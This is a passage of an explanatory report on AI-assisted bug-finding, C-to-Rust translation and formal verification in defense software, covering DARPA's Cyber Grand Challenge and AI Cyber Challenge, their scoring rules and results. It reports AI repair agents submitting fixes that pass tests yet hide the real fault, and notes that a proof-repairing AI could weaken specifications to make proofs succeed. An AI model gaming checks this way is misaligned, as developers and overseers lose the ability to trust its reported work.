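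A second difficulty is deciding what counts as a correct translation. For messages of up to 64 bytes, the Rust program should do exactly what the C program does. Longer messages overflow the C program's buffer, and the translation should not reproduce that. The Rust program might instead refuse the message, cut it short or stop. Someone has to choose among these, because the C code does not show which is right.

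MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the translators but is not one of the teams building them. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (2026) describes its public tests, which include sets of several dozen C programs, each written or chosen to exercise particular features of the language, and much larger milestone projects. The laboratory has also published results, but its report on one set of 150 programs combines those of all the teams. *ORBIT* (2026), which presents a competing translator, says the report gives overall failure rates and types of failure but not which team failed on which program. Outsiders can therefore see what is difficult to translate but not which approach works best. ORBIT's developers tested their own system on the programs that had caused the most failures and measured success by the share of test inputs for which the translated program gave the right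 output.

Outside TRACTOR, AI systems were translating complete programs by 2026. *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (Stenberg, 2026) discusses two AI rewrites of curl, a widely used data-transfer program whose development Stenberg leads. One cost $8,600, according to its makers. Stenberg is unimpressed because the AI models had trained on curl's code, and because curl has excellent documentation and thousands of tests for checking a new version. He argues that writing the code once was never the hard part, and that curl's quality comes from years of use and feedback. Old military software probably has fewer tests and may never have been public, so TRACTOR's teams face a harder problem than the curl rewrites did.

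Google's security team used AI to replace giflib, a C library for reading images, with a Rust version. The team relied on differential fuzzing, which feeds both versions the same generated inputs and looks for differences in behavior. The new library was as fast as the old one. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the translation needed continuing human oversight.

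### What memory safety leaves untouched

A correct translation also preserves the original program's mistakes in logic. In Li and colleagues' comparison, 36 of the 234 driver vulnerabilities would have survived in Rust. Neither Rust nor CHERI would have stopped any of the seven that involved permissions. In the larger set of kernel flaws, one Linux storage driver did not check whether a program had the authority to add or remove storage devices, although every memory access in the driver was valid. Another driver followed its specification and retried a failed operation continuously, which kept the processor from doing anything else.

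Even flawless Rust code on a CHERI processor would not stop the drone from accepting a stranger's commands if the program doesn't check credentials. Someone has to notice that the check is missing, either by trying to prove that the program meets the requirement or by searching the finished program for flaws, as AI systems increasingly do.

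## DARPA's contests for automatic bug-finding

DARPA has twice held contests for cyber reasoning systems, programs that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. The organizers planted flaws beforehand so they could count how many the systems missed, whereas the HACMS red team could report only the flaws it found.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

More than 100 teams entered the first contest, which began in 2014, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. According to DARPA's *CGC*, the final was the first hacking tournament played entirely by machines. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge* records that it ran for 96 rounds in a little over nine hours.

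The organizers wrote small network programs for the event, each with at least one flaw, and gave the machines only the compiled versions. Each machine ran its own copies, which it could replace with repaired ones. It could also attack the other machines' copies by submitting a proof of vulnerability, an input that makes a program crash in a controlled way or reveal secret data.

Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain how they designed the scoring. A program that does nothing is perfectly secure, so they could not reward security alone. For each program and round, they multiplied three numbers:

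score = availability × security × evaluation.

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if a repaired program failed its tests or used too much time or memory. Security was 2 if no competitor broke the program in that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 plus the share of the six competitors that the machine successfully attacked. A machine scored 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3 if its program worked perfectly and withstood every attack, and if it broke three of its six rivals' copies.

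A machine that did nothing scored 2 for each program that nobody could break and 1 for each of the others. Replacing a program took it offline for a round, so it scored 0 for that round. A repair therefore raised a machine's score only if a competitor would otherwise have broken the program, and competitors broke only 20 of the 82 sets of programs.

In *the only winning move*, the blogger fuzyll (2016) calculated from the published data that a machine that did nothing would have come third and won $750,000.

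| Machine | Score |
|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 |
| Xandra | 262,036 |
| Idle machine (calculated) | 258,500 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 |

The idle machine's score may be slightly too high, because some attacks that failed against repaired programs might have worked against the originals. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won $2 million even though data took so long to reach it that it did nothing for about the last 30 rounds. By fuzyll's figures, it gained its whole lead over the idle machine in the first 30 rounds.

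The scoring also had side effects. Price and colleagues followed the maxim that "you get what you measure". They wanted machines to correct individual flaws instead of adding general-purpose defenses, so they penalized extra memory and processing time. But the programs were so small that the organizers had to pad them with an unneeded document and a pointless calculation. Some teams removed the padding and used the memory and processing time this saved for general-purpose defenses.

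DARPA (2016) announced that the winner would also play against people, in the capture-the-flag tournament at DEF CON. Mayhem came last of 15 teams. LegitBS (2016), the group that ran the tournament, published final scores of 113,555 for the winning team, 73,368 for the team in fourteenth place and 72,047 for Mayhem, and noted that Mayhem had been ahead of human teams at several points. Mayhem's developers say in ForAllSecure's *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?* that technical problems made the comparison not entirely fair, and recall that the machine contest had something like 100 mostly easy programs, while the human one had about a dozen harder ones. In 2016 the best machine could keep up with the weakest human finalists but was far behind the best.

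### Real software and language models

DARPA returned to the problem in 2023 with the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which it ran with ARPA-H, a US government health research agency. This time, competitors worked on real open-source programs with their source code and could use large language models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported the contest. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's description of its system, notes that finalists had to publish their code.

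The most detailed account is by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*. They had access to all seven finalists' code and the organizers' database, but many of them had competed for the winner, Team Atlanta, and others had competed for two other finalists or worked for Kudu Dynamics, which organized the contest. ARPA-H and Team Atlanta paid for the research. The scores come from the official database, so these ties matter mainly for the paper's explanations of who did well and why.

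A semifinal in August 2024 cut 42 teams to seven. It also exposed a fault in the rules, which gave points for a repair only if the system had first proved the flaw itself. This hurt systems that were better at repairing flaws than at finding them. In the final, the organizers tested each repair against the proofs from all the teams.

The final lasted about 143 hours, during which no human could help the systems. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. The systems received 53 challenge projects, which were versions of programs from OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. The programs ranged from 16,000 lines of code to 4.9 million for the largest, the network analyzer Wireshark.

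Five of the 53 projects did not count toward the score because they lacked a harness, a small program that passes generated inputs to the code under test. The other 48 contained 63 planted flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java. In 16 of these projects, a flaw could be anywhere in the program. In the remaining 32, the system received a recent change to the code and had to determine whether it had introduced a flaw. Some projects contained no planted flaws, so any the systems found there would be real.

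The organizers wrote most of the flaws by hand, modeling them on old ones, because a language model might have seen a published flaw during training. For one of the five curl tasks, they added an entire new protocol to the program, according to *AIxCC curl details* (2025), a post on the blog of curl's lead developer. Flaws written for a contest may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones, so the success rates apply only roughly to real flaws.

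### How the final rewarded repairs

A system could make four kinds of submission. The points reflect how much work each would save a developer.

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 1 to 2 |
| Repair | 3 to 6 |
| Judgment on whether another tool's warning is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle that links the findings about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

Except for bundles, an immediate submission earned full points and a last-minute one earned half. The organizers then reduced a system's total for each project according to its accuracy r, the share of its submissions that were correct. Zhang and colleagues report a negligible reduction at 90 percent accuracy, 6 percent at 50 percent and 13 percent at 40 percent. These figures match the formula

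score = points × (1 − (1 − r)⁴).

Suppose a system proves a flaw immediately, for 2 points, and submits a correct repair at the last minute, for 3. If it submits nothing else, it keeps all 5 points. If it also submits two wrong repairs, half its submissions are correct, and the score falls to 5 × (1 − 0.5⁴) ≈ 4.7. With six wrong repairs instead of two, a quarter are correct, and the score falls to 5 × (1 − 0.75⁴) ≈ 3.4.

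The formula penalized the first mistakes very lightly. A single wrong repair would have lowered the score by only 0.06, while a correct one was worth at least 3 points. A system with two correct submissions would therefore gain on average from submitting another repair with a one-in-twenty chance of being right. Few maintainers would welcome repairs with such low odds of being correct. However, a system that kept guessing would soon have lowered its score considerably.

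### What the systems found and repaired

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the corrected results of the final. DARPA (2024) reported the semifinal results, and the semifinal total in the table is calculated from DARPA's percentages.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one system | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
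| Repaired by at least one system | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Repaired, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |

Most of the improvement came from finding more flaws. The systems found more than twice the share of flaws that they had a year earlier, while the share of found flaws they repaired rose only from 68 to 80 percent. The comparison is approximate because the two rounds used different software and rules.

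Many reports give lower figures for the final because they use an early count of the planted flaws. AIxCC's slides at DEF CON in August 2025 listed 70 planted flaws, of which the systems had found 77 percent and repaired 61 percent. News outlets such as CyberScoop published those percentages. The administrators later recounted and arrived at 63 planted flaws, which raised both percentages because the numbers found and repaired did not change. DARPA corrected its announcement, but a DARPA podcast still uses the figure of 70. The corrected announcement also wrongly says that teams repaired 68 percent "of the vulnerabilities identified". Teams repaired 43 flaws, which is 68 percent of the 63 planted and 80 percent of those identified.

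The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, six in C programs and 12 in Java programs. The maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the C flaws. The systems produced repairs for 11 of the 18, all in Java. Zhang and colleagues count 25 real flaws in ten projects and 12 repairs. They worked later and had the complete database, which may explain the difference, but they do not reconcile their figures with DARPA's. According to both accounts, every system found at least one real flaw.

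DARPA reported that the systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a repair, but this average excludes flaws they never repaired. DARPA also reported an average cost of $152 per task, counting each successful proof, repair, judgment or bundle as a task. Total spending on computing and language models was $359,000, which implies about 2,360 successful tasks. But Zhang and colleagues count only 590 submissions, right and wrong, after excluding duplicates. The average cost therefore seems to include many repeated submissions. One team alone sent more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

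Team Atlanta, the winner, spent $103,300 and submitted 31 correct repairs, or about $3,300 each, including the cost of finding the flaws. This is a better estimate of the price of a repair than DARPA's figure, and it is more than 20 times as high. It is still cheap compared with months of expert work, but it excludes the two years the team spent building the system.

### Seven designs and what decided the ranking

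All seven systems combined conventional fuzzing with language models, but some relied on the models more than others. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) reports that some also submitted uncertain results more readily than others.

| Team | Design | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Many independent methods side by side | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | Fixed sequence of steps, with models only where older tools fell short | 219.4 |
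| Theori | Models in charge of most of the work | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | Simple structure with many different model strategies | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 53 cooperating components | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Mainly conventional fuzzing | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | Several models working in parallel or as substitutes for each other | 9.6 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to reliability. Team Atlanta's system scored throughout the final's seven phases. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive at first but gained little after the third and fourth phases. The likely cause was Wireshark, which needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled. Lacrosse's main scheduling computer ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-highest score for proofs, but a fault in its submission software cost it most of its points for repairs. Even the winning system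 failed without warning on every project based on Apache POI, a Java library for office documents.

Trail of Bits finished second, ahead of Theori, because its submissions were more accurate. Only 20 of Theori's 63 repairs, excluding duplicates, were correct. Theori lost 16.3 points for inaccuracy, while Trail of Bits lost 0.6. Without these penalties, Theori would have beaten Trail of Bits by 227.0 points to 220.0. Trail of Bits won $1.5 million more in prize money than Theori.

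The researchers conclude that the main obstacle is building a dependable system rather than inventing better methods. This explanation is favorable to all the finalists, because it blames their lost points on breakdowns instead of weak ideas. Some of the diagnoses are also guesses, because the teams sent the organizers only selected records of what their systems did. But a laboratory test of repairs provides independent support for the conclusion. The researchers gave the planted flaws to two existing AI agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and one of Team Atlanta's components. Between them, the agents correctly repaired nine flaws that no complete system had repaired during the final.

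To test how much the language models contributed, the researchers also ran conventional fuzzers alone on the same projects. The complete systems found 22 planted flaws that the fuzzers missed. Fuzzers have trouble with programs that accept only complex, structured input, such as certain PDF files, because random changes rarely produce a valid file. A language model can read the code and infer what input the program accepts. In 15 of the 22 cases, however, the systems had been told which code had recently changed, which made the task easier than searching a whole program.

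The complete systems in turn missed some flaws that the fuzzers found, mostly because of practical problems. For example, one flaw in the system software systemd crashed the program only on its second run, so systems that ran each proof once discarded a valid proof.

### Repairs that pass the tests and are still wrong

An automatic check of a repair compiles the repaired program, reruns the input that caused the failure and runs the project's own tests. Zhang and colleagues had experts examine repairs that passed all these checks. Claude Code produced passing repairs for 53 planted flaws, and 20 of those repairs (38 percent) were wrong. Team Atlanta's component produced passing repairs for 57, of which 26 (46 percent) were wrong.

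Some wrong repairs stopped the crash but left its cause in place. For instance, when a program ran forever on certain inputs, an agent might set an arbitrary limit on the number of repetitions instead of correcting the loop. Other repairs were incomplete, as when an agent corrected one place where a program used freed memory, even though the fault was in a shared routine that other parts of the program also called.

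A third group of repairs changed what the program did. After one repair, an image library no longer crashed but calculated the wrong colors at the edges of pictures. Another stopped an archive tool from writing outside its folder but also rewrote links it should have left alone. The projects' tests did not cover either case. A few repairs introduced new bugs, such as a memory leak, and others failed because the agent lacked specialist knowledge. In one Wireshark repair, the agent relied on the length stated in a network packet instead of the length the program had verified.

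The project's tests serve as a weak specification here. Programmers write tests for the mistakes they expect, but an automatic repair may go wrong in a way that no human programmer would. For example, if an agent fixed the overflow in the drone's radio routine by refusing every message longer than 60 bytes, the repair would pass any test suite that used only messages within that limit, but the drone would ignore valid commands of 61 to 64 bytes.

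The competing systems mostly did better than the two agents. About 84 percent of Team Atlanta's repairs and 79 percent of Trail of Bits' were correct. All 11 of Shellphish's repairs were correct, perhaps because it fuzzed each repaired program for five minutes before submitting, though the researchers think the mix of flaws it repaired also helped. The more accurate systems generally tested a repair against several different proofs, fuzzed the repaired program or had a model review the repair. These checks reduce the number of wrong repairs, but developers still have to find out whether each repair they receive is correct.

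### What changed in 2026

The final tested the language models of mid-2025, and by early 2026 newer ones had made its results out of date. Zhang and colleagues cite Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and new tests of coding agents as evidence that models had become much better at both finding and repairing flaws. They expect stronger models to allow simpler systems than the finalists', but they still see a role for conventional tools because models can produce false information and give different answers on different runs.

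The effects soon appeared in public records. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, an article from the French technology site Clubic, reports more than 100,000 newly recorded vulnerabilities by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It also finds that attackers still exploit about 1.4 percent of recorded vulnerabilities. Since the total has doubled, the number they exploit has also roughly doubled.

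Repairs have not kept pace with bug-finding. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, published by Infosecurity Magazine in November 2026, cited a critical review in which VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that maintainers had been told about, so by that count about 4 percent had a fix.

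The contest and the ledger count repairs differently, so this does not mean that AI became worse at repairs after the contest, where the systems repaired 80 percent of the planted flaws they found. The contest counted a repair as soon as the organizers accepted it. The ledger marks a flaw as fixed only after the software's maintainers have confirmed it, decided whether it matters, checked that the repair does not break anything and released a new version. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some of the entries were probably too recent for anyone to have finished this work.

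The contest's organizers had already seen part of the problem when they reported the real flaws found in the contest. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation that took part, concluded that cyber reasoning systems should check a project's documentation to learn which problems it accepts as security bugs. Otherwise, maintainers have to sort through reports of behavior they consider harmless or intended.

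Better models can take over more of this checking, but someone still has to decide what a program should do. The wrong repairs show that a project's tests are often not enough to determine this. A published flaw without a fix may help attackers more than users, so finding flaws faster improves security only if repairs reach users before attackers exploit the flaws.

### Why a long list of bugs does not show that none remain

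Price and colleagues write that the Cyber Grand Challenge would have been unnecessary if any technique could list all of a program's exploitable flaws. Since none can, they measured a program's security by whether the other machines broke it. In the final, 62 of the 82 sets of programs, about three quarters, survived even though the organizers had put at least one flaw in each set. Survival therefore did not show that a program was secure.

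Surviving such a search is little evidence that a program is secure. If a program has a 50 percent chance of being flawed, and a flawed program has a 20 in 82 chance of being broken, then by the formula for failed attacks, surviving the contest lowers the chance of a flaw to about 43 percent.

The AI Cyber Challenge's systems were much better searchers, but together they still missed nine of the 63 planted flaws. Suppose that a program has N flaws and that a search finds each one independently with probability p. On average N(1 − p) flaws remain, and the probability that none do is

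pᴺ.

If each flaw has a 54/63 chance of being caught, or about 86 percent, independently of the others, a program with ten flaws has about a 21 percent chance of having them all caught. A program with 100 flaws would keep about 14 of them, any one of which may be enough for an attacker, and its chance of having none left would be about one in five million.

Outside a contest, nobody knows N or p. A search that finds 86 flaws may have missed 14 others or 1,000, and nobody can tell which from the number found. A rising count may mean that software is getting worse or that the search has improved. If the same tool finds nothing on a second run, the program may have no flaws left, or it may have flaws of a kind the tool cannot detect.

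One flaw can also keep others from being found. In the Java library PDFBox, a planted flaw repeatedly stalled the program, which kept the systems from reaching two others. Repairing the first flaw would have led to more discoveries, even though the program had improved. Some flaws were too hard for any of the seven systems. Two in curl required exact cryptographic calculations, which the language models kept getting wrong.

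A proof also covers inputs that no fuzzer or language model would try, so it does not depend on how well anyone searches. Translating a program into safe Rust similarly removes memory errors as a class instead of one at a time. A proof checker can confirm a proof written by an AI system, but no such checker exists to confirm that an AI system has looked everywhere for bugs.

Bug-finding can start on existing software right away, and it examines the actual program rather than a model of it. It can therefore uncover mistakes in a proof's assumptions, such as the cache flaw that seL4's developers announced in 2026.

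Automatic bug-finding also needs a definition of a flaw. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a proof of vulnerability had to make the program behave abnormally, for example by crashing it. A search for such behavior would miss the flaw in a drone that obeys a stranger's well-formed commands, and a proof of memory safety would not rule that flaw out either.

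## Bringing proofs into ordinary defense engineering

The Little Bird flew under prepared attacks in February 2017. Nine years later, the Pentagon was still drafting a strategy for moving formal methods from research into the systems it buys. The Senate Armed Services Committee had ordered the strategy, according to *Provable Security* (Shull, 2026), a presentation by the Pentagon official in charge of software technology. Shull counts more than 20 cases in which DARPA's work reached a military acquisition program. He attributes the slow spread of formal methods to a shortage of experts, tools that fit poorly into existing development, an exaggerated idea of the cost, and a lack of policies that reward adoption.

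### What engineers thought of the tools

Engineers at the defense contractor BAE Systems tried several tools on a large C++ program for electronic warfare, and *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (Li, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The engineers had little interest in learning a new specification language, so the team ruled out proof assistants such as Coq from the start.

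The remaining tools could still be demanding. Frama-Clang needed seven lines of annotation to verify a five-line loop that adds the numbers from 0 to 9. It requires an invariant, a statement that holds before and after every pass through the loop. If i is the next number to add and j is the total so far, a suitable invariant is

j = i(i − 1)/2 and 0 ≤ i ≤ 10.

The loop ends when i = 10, so j = 45. The programmer also has to name a quantity that falls with every pass, such as 10 − i, to prove that the loop ends. The engineers thought this was obvious, and having to spell it out lowered their confidence in the tool. Their annotations asked only for a proof that the result was greater than 0, and a wrong total could also meet that condition.

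BAE's documented requirements described the whole system, so someone would first have had to work out what each function should do. The engineers preferred static analyzers, which need no annotations. These produced more than 160,000 warnings, about 40,000 of them in library code. On a short file with several known bugs, two analyzers reported nothing, and the other three gave one, three and 17 warnings. The analyzer that gave 17 missed a memory leak that another one found. This was one team's experience, but it shows why an engineer with a deadline might give up on such tools.

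### Cost, changing code and procurement

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software*, DARPA's deputy director, Rob McHenry, argues that formal methods cost more at first but save most of the time programmers spend on debugging. He also cites Amazon's use of the methods as evidence that the Pentagon can adopt them widely. That comparison is weaker than it sounds because, as Cofer (2024) points out in *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)*, big technology companies have highly skilled staff and control their own development processes, while defense contractors struggle to recruit experts.

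Civil aviation provides better evidence about cost. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) reports that Airbus replaced unit tests of some safety-critical code with proofs. It cites industry surveys that put typical savings at 30 to 50 percent, although Airbus has published no figures of its own. Aircraft makers already pay for extensive testing to satisfy certifiers, so proofs can replace an existing expense, but they may add to the cost of a military program that does less testing. Shull reports that a 2025 Pentagon assessment of one product found benefits for cost, quality and schedule, but gives no numbers.

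Frequent code changes add to the cost. One of the Pentagon's main software policies requires programs to deliver working software at least once a year, and each new version can break existing proofs. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), a survey of people in industry and academia, recommends research into making proofs easier to maintain.

A panel at the 2026 seL4 summit set out to discuss a deadlock in procurement. Companies won't invest in verified software until there is a market for it, the market won't grow until authorities require it, and authorities won't require it until the technology matures. Existing rules can also penalize verification. Under an earlier draft of a European standard for operating systems, the maker of a verified kernel would still have had to supply weaker evidence, such as a scan for memory errors. June Andronick of Proofcraft persuaded the drafters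 to accept formal verification as a way to reduce risk, but they had not yet finished the standard.

### CASE: security requirements in the model

DARPA's Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE) program funded tools that add security to an architecture model before programmers write the code. *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale* (Cofer, Amundson and colleagues, 2022) explains the tools using the example of a surveillance drone. Its mission computer originally had four software components: a radio, an old route planner running on Linux, a program that divides routes into waypoints, and a link to the flight computer.

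1. **Analysis.** Tools examine the model for weaknesses. Here they identified the ground station and the route planner as the main sources of attack, which led to seven new requirements.
2. **Transformation.** The engineer selects a protection for each requirement, and the tool inserts it into the model. Filters block malformed messages, monitors raise an alarm if a route enters a forbidden area, and the planner moves into a virtual machine.
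3. **Proof.** AGREE, the contract checker from HACMS, verifies the new design. Another tool generates each filter from its contract and proves that the compiled program matches it.
4. **Build.** A third tool generates the code that connects the components and configures seL4.

The build step narrows a gap in HACMS, where mostly no proof connected the model to the generated system. Let F(model) be the information flows in the model and F(build) those in the generated configuration. Automatic solvers check that

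F(model) = F(build),

so the build neither loses a connection nor adds one. The check does not cover what the messages contain.

CASE also dealt with a threat that HACMS had left out. Before the drone accepts commands, it checks which software the ground station is running. This check can exclude a station whose software an attacker has altered, but not a disloyal operator using the proper software.

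Engineers from a Collins Aerospace product team then used the tools in a laboratory to connect wireless tablets to the avionics of the CH-47F helicopter. They had no previous experience with formal methods and needed the researchers' help to write the specifications, but they did most of the work and finished on time and within budget. Programmers had to write the network components by hand, including those facing the untrusted wireless network, where an attack would probably begin. Nobody had updated seL4's proofs for the processor boards. The researchers report that the surveillance drone withstood various attacks, but they don't say who carried these out or how long the attackers had.

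### SafeDocs: verified readers for file formats

A filter for malformed messages needs an exact definition of a well-formed one. DARPA's Safe Documents program (SafeDocs), which began in 2018, worked on such definitions and on parsers, the routines that read input. If L is the set of valid inputs, a correct parser satisfies

accepts(x) ⇔ x ∈ L.

For PDF files, L was unclear. The standard has about 1,000 pages and relies on more than 70 other documents, and programs interpret it differently. A virus scanner may therefore approve a file that a PDF reader interprets in a different, harmful way. SafeDocs researchers proposed 117 clarifications to the standard, and the standards body ISO had approved 88 of them by June 2023, according to DARPA (2023). They also wrote a machine-readable model of PDF with more than 1,700 rules. SafeDocs manager Wallach (2025) says in the talk *Parsers* that they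 found over 600 problems in existing PDF software.

In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake*, Bratus, the program's former manager, recommends generating a parser directly from such a model, so that no programmer can forget a check. How strong a guarantee this gives depends on the tool. DARPA describes the parsers generated by one tool, DaeDaLus, as memory-safe, which is a weaker guarantee than the condition above. Strict parsers also reject many PDF files that break the rules harmlessly and that ordinary PDF software opens. SafeDocs addressed this by defining simpler, safer subsets of formats, an approach that probably suits new military messages better than old documents.

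A generated parser also has to replace the one a product already uses. BAE Systems took part in SafeDocs, but its electronic warfare engineers wanted to check their existing parsers against a specification. Li and colleagues found no tool that could do this.

### Does parsing cause 80 percent of vulnerabilities?

DARPA has justified its work on parsers with a figure of 80 percent, but what the figure refers to has changed over time. In the 2021 talk *DARPA SafeDocs*, Bratus said DARPA and the research organization MITRE estimated that 80 percent of software vulnerabilities result from incorrect input validation. Wallach's slides say that hand-written parsers in C or C++ are "(allegedly)" the source of 80 percent of recorded vulnerabilities, but cite no study. DARPA's *SafeDocuments (SafeDocs) Program* (2025) says instead that SafeDocs will eliminate 80 percent of vulnerabilities in "data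 ingest". This is a claim about how well the tools work, and the document includes no test of it.

Public records neither confirm nor refute the first version. CIRCL's *CWE-20 Improper Input Validation* listed 17,287 vulnerabilities with that label in mid-2026. That total covers all years, yet is less than a fifth of the more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities that Clubic reported for 2026 up to mid-November. But the label is so general that its use is discouraged, and many input errors are listed under more specific names, such as buffer overflows.

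The 439 kernel vulnerabilities from the CHERI study allow a rough test of the second version, because kernels are mostly C code. If parsing errors accounted for 80 percent of these flaws, at most 87 could have another cause. Yet 113 involved the use of memory after its release, which usually results from confusion about when to release it. Even if all 326 others were parsing errors, at least 26 of these 113 would have to be as well, and the others include a flaw in a driver that never checked whether a program had the necessary authority. The claim therefore looks implausible for kernels, though it could be closer to the truth for programs that mostly read files.

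The figure also overlaps with the estimate that about 70 percent of flaws in critical systems involve memory safety. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) uses that estimate to argue for replacing C. If both percentages applied to the same software, at least 80 + 70 − 100 = 50 percent of flaws would belong to both groups, as the drone's unchecked message length does. DARPA's 2025 document also says that HACMS found parsers responsible for "a significant fraction" of vulnerabilities, and the evidence supports that wording better than any of the three claims.

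### PROVERS and INSPECTA

In March 2023 DARPA announced Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS), a program to develop verification tools for engineers without training in proofs. DARPA's *PROVERS* describes three phases over 42 months. Some teams build the tools, and others supply military platforms to try them on. A red team attacks the results, and a separate federally funded research center evaluates them.

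Collins Aerospace leads one of the teams, INSPECTA. Its tools are meant to run inside engineers' existing development process. An engineer describes the system's components and contracts in a model. Whenever someone submits a change, AGREE checks the contracts again and sends an email if a check fails. Another tool generates the outline of each component in Rust, along with its contract. The programmer fills in the code, and Verus, a Rust verification tool, checks it against the contract. Verus uses an extension of Rust for specifications and proofs, which avoids part of the language problem that BAE's engineers complained about.

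Contracts limit how much has to be verified again after a change. Suppose a programmer rewrites the component that decrypts a drone's messages. If the new version still meets the old contract, the proof about the whole system remains valid, and only that component needs verifying again. If the contract changes, AGREE also has to check the components that depend on it.

INSPECTA plans two ways to reduce repairs to existing proofs. Researchers at the University of Kansas are developing AI that mends broken proofs. A proof checker can catch its mistakes, provided the AI may not weaken the specification to make a proof succeed. Proofcraft is restructuring seL4's proofs to establish, once, that

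for every board b, conditions(b) ⇒ the kernel is correct on b.

Moving seL4 to a new board would then require only an automatic check of the conditions, which would help with boards like those in the CH-47F demonstration.

By September 2025 the team had run Collins's mission software for groups of drones, unchanged, in a virtual machine on seL4. Cofer (2025), in *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System*, reports that the software completed a simulated surveillance mission on real computer hardware. Two applications did not fit on the single processor core available and ran elsewhere in the simulation. This matches the first of the four steps on the Little Bird, and the team had yet to add a firewall and behavior monitor. But the work has stronger proofs to build on than HACMS did, because seL4's security proofs for 64-bit Arm now cover its support for virtual machines.

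The published effort figures come from *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Tahat, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) and are for a small example, the temperature control of an incubator for newborns. The researchers first asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to write the contracts from the English requirements. It worked for more than 33 minutes and read about 19 million tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) without finishing a single contract block. The researchers then gave it reusable rules and feedback from the verification tools, and it produced more than 40 contracts. In a further experiment, it repaired and verified the application code in under 20 minutes.

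The rules may not account for all of the improvement, because the agent also moved to a newer model. The researchers' videos label it as GPT 5.1 before the rules and GPT 5.2 afterwards. The figures also exclude the hours that people spent developing the rules or checking whether the contracts match the meaning of the English requirements.

PROVERS appears to have published no red-team results by late 2026. If work began in 2024, the program will run until at least mid-2027.

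### The Capstone pilots

DARPA launched the Resilient Software Systems Capstone in 2024 to try its tools on systems already in service. The agency shares the cost with the armed forces, and each project lasts about 24 months. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* says the projects will measure resilience, cost, time and required expertise. The results will go into a guide for other programs.

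The Air Force announced the first pilot in June 2025, on the MQ-9 Reaper drone. Projects with the Army, the Navy and a joint team from NASA and the Space Force were to follow. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the Air Force team chose the Reaper partly because it had lower technical barriers. Starting with an easier system is sensible, but the pilot's costs may not be a good predictor of costs on more difficult ones.

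Accounts of the work differ somewhat. The Reaper's chief engineer told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the tools would analyze past versions of the aircraft's software to show that the tools find more flaws than conventional testing. MilitarySpot's *DARPA Calls on Industry to Assist With DOD Cybersecurity* describes red-team attacks on each system before and after engineers retrofit it with formal methods. Only the second plan would measure how much harder the retrofit makes an attack.

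Even then, the two attacks would be about two years apart, and AI has made finding flaws much easier in that time. The second team might find more flaws just because it has better tools. DARPA could check for this by having that team also attack the original software, much as HACMS ran the same attacks on both versions of its aircraft in 2017.

DARPA also offers seed money for smaller, 18-month Accelerator projects, in which toolmakers work with defense contractors. These projects, too, include red-team attacks before and after the changes. The table shows what was public by late 2026.

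| Project | Public | Promised |
|---|---|---|
| PROVERS | Tools, simulated mission, small AI experiments | Red-team results and independent evaluation |
| MQ-9 pilot | Goals and schedule | Attack results, cost, time and expertise |
| Other Capstone pilots | Planned partners | All results |
| Accelerator | Terms of the projects | Attack results and effort |
| Pentagon strategy | Outline and draft levels | Final strategy and guide |

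### Five levels of assurance

The Pentagon's draft strategy would let programs begin with inexpensive methods and add stronger ones later. Shull's "Ratcheting Levels" specify what a contractor must deliver at each stage, so procurement officials could write those requirements into a contract.

| Level | Deliverable |
|---|---|
| 1 | Description of the system's architecture, extracted automatically |
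| 2 | Descriptions of all valid inputs at every interface |
| 3 | Certificate of memory safety for each module and the whole system |
| 4 | Models and proofs of stated properties |
| 5 | Specifications of functional correctness, with proofs of security against defined threats |

On the drone, level 1 would reveal an unexpected connection between the camera and the flight computer. Level 3 would rule out the overflow from a 200-byte message. A stranger's valid command to stop the motors could pass the first three levels. Level 4 would rule it out only if someone had chosen to specify that the drone must obey nobody but its operator, so a contract would need to name the properties as well as the level. Shull sums up level 2 as locking every door, but it has a similar weakness, because the contractor delivers only a description of valid inputs and the software still has to reject the others.

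The levels were still a proposal in May 2026, and Shull was asking for comments.

### Wider adoption or stronger proofs

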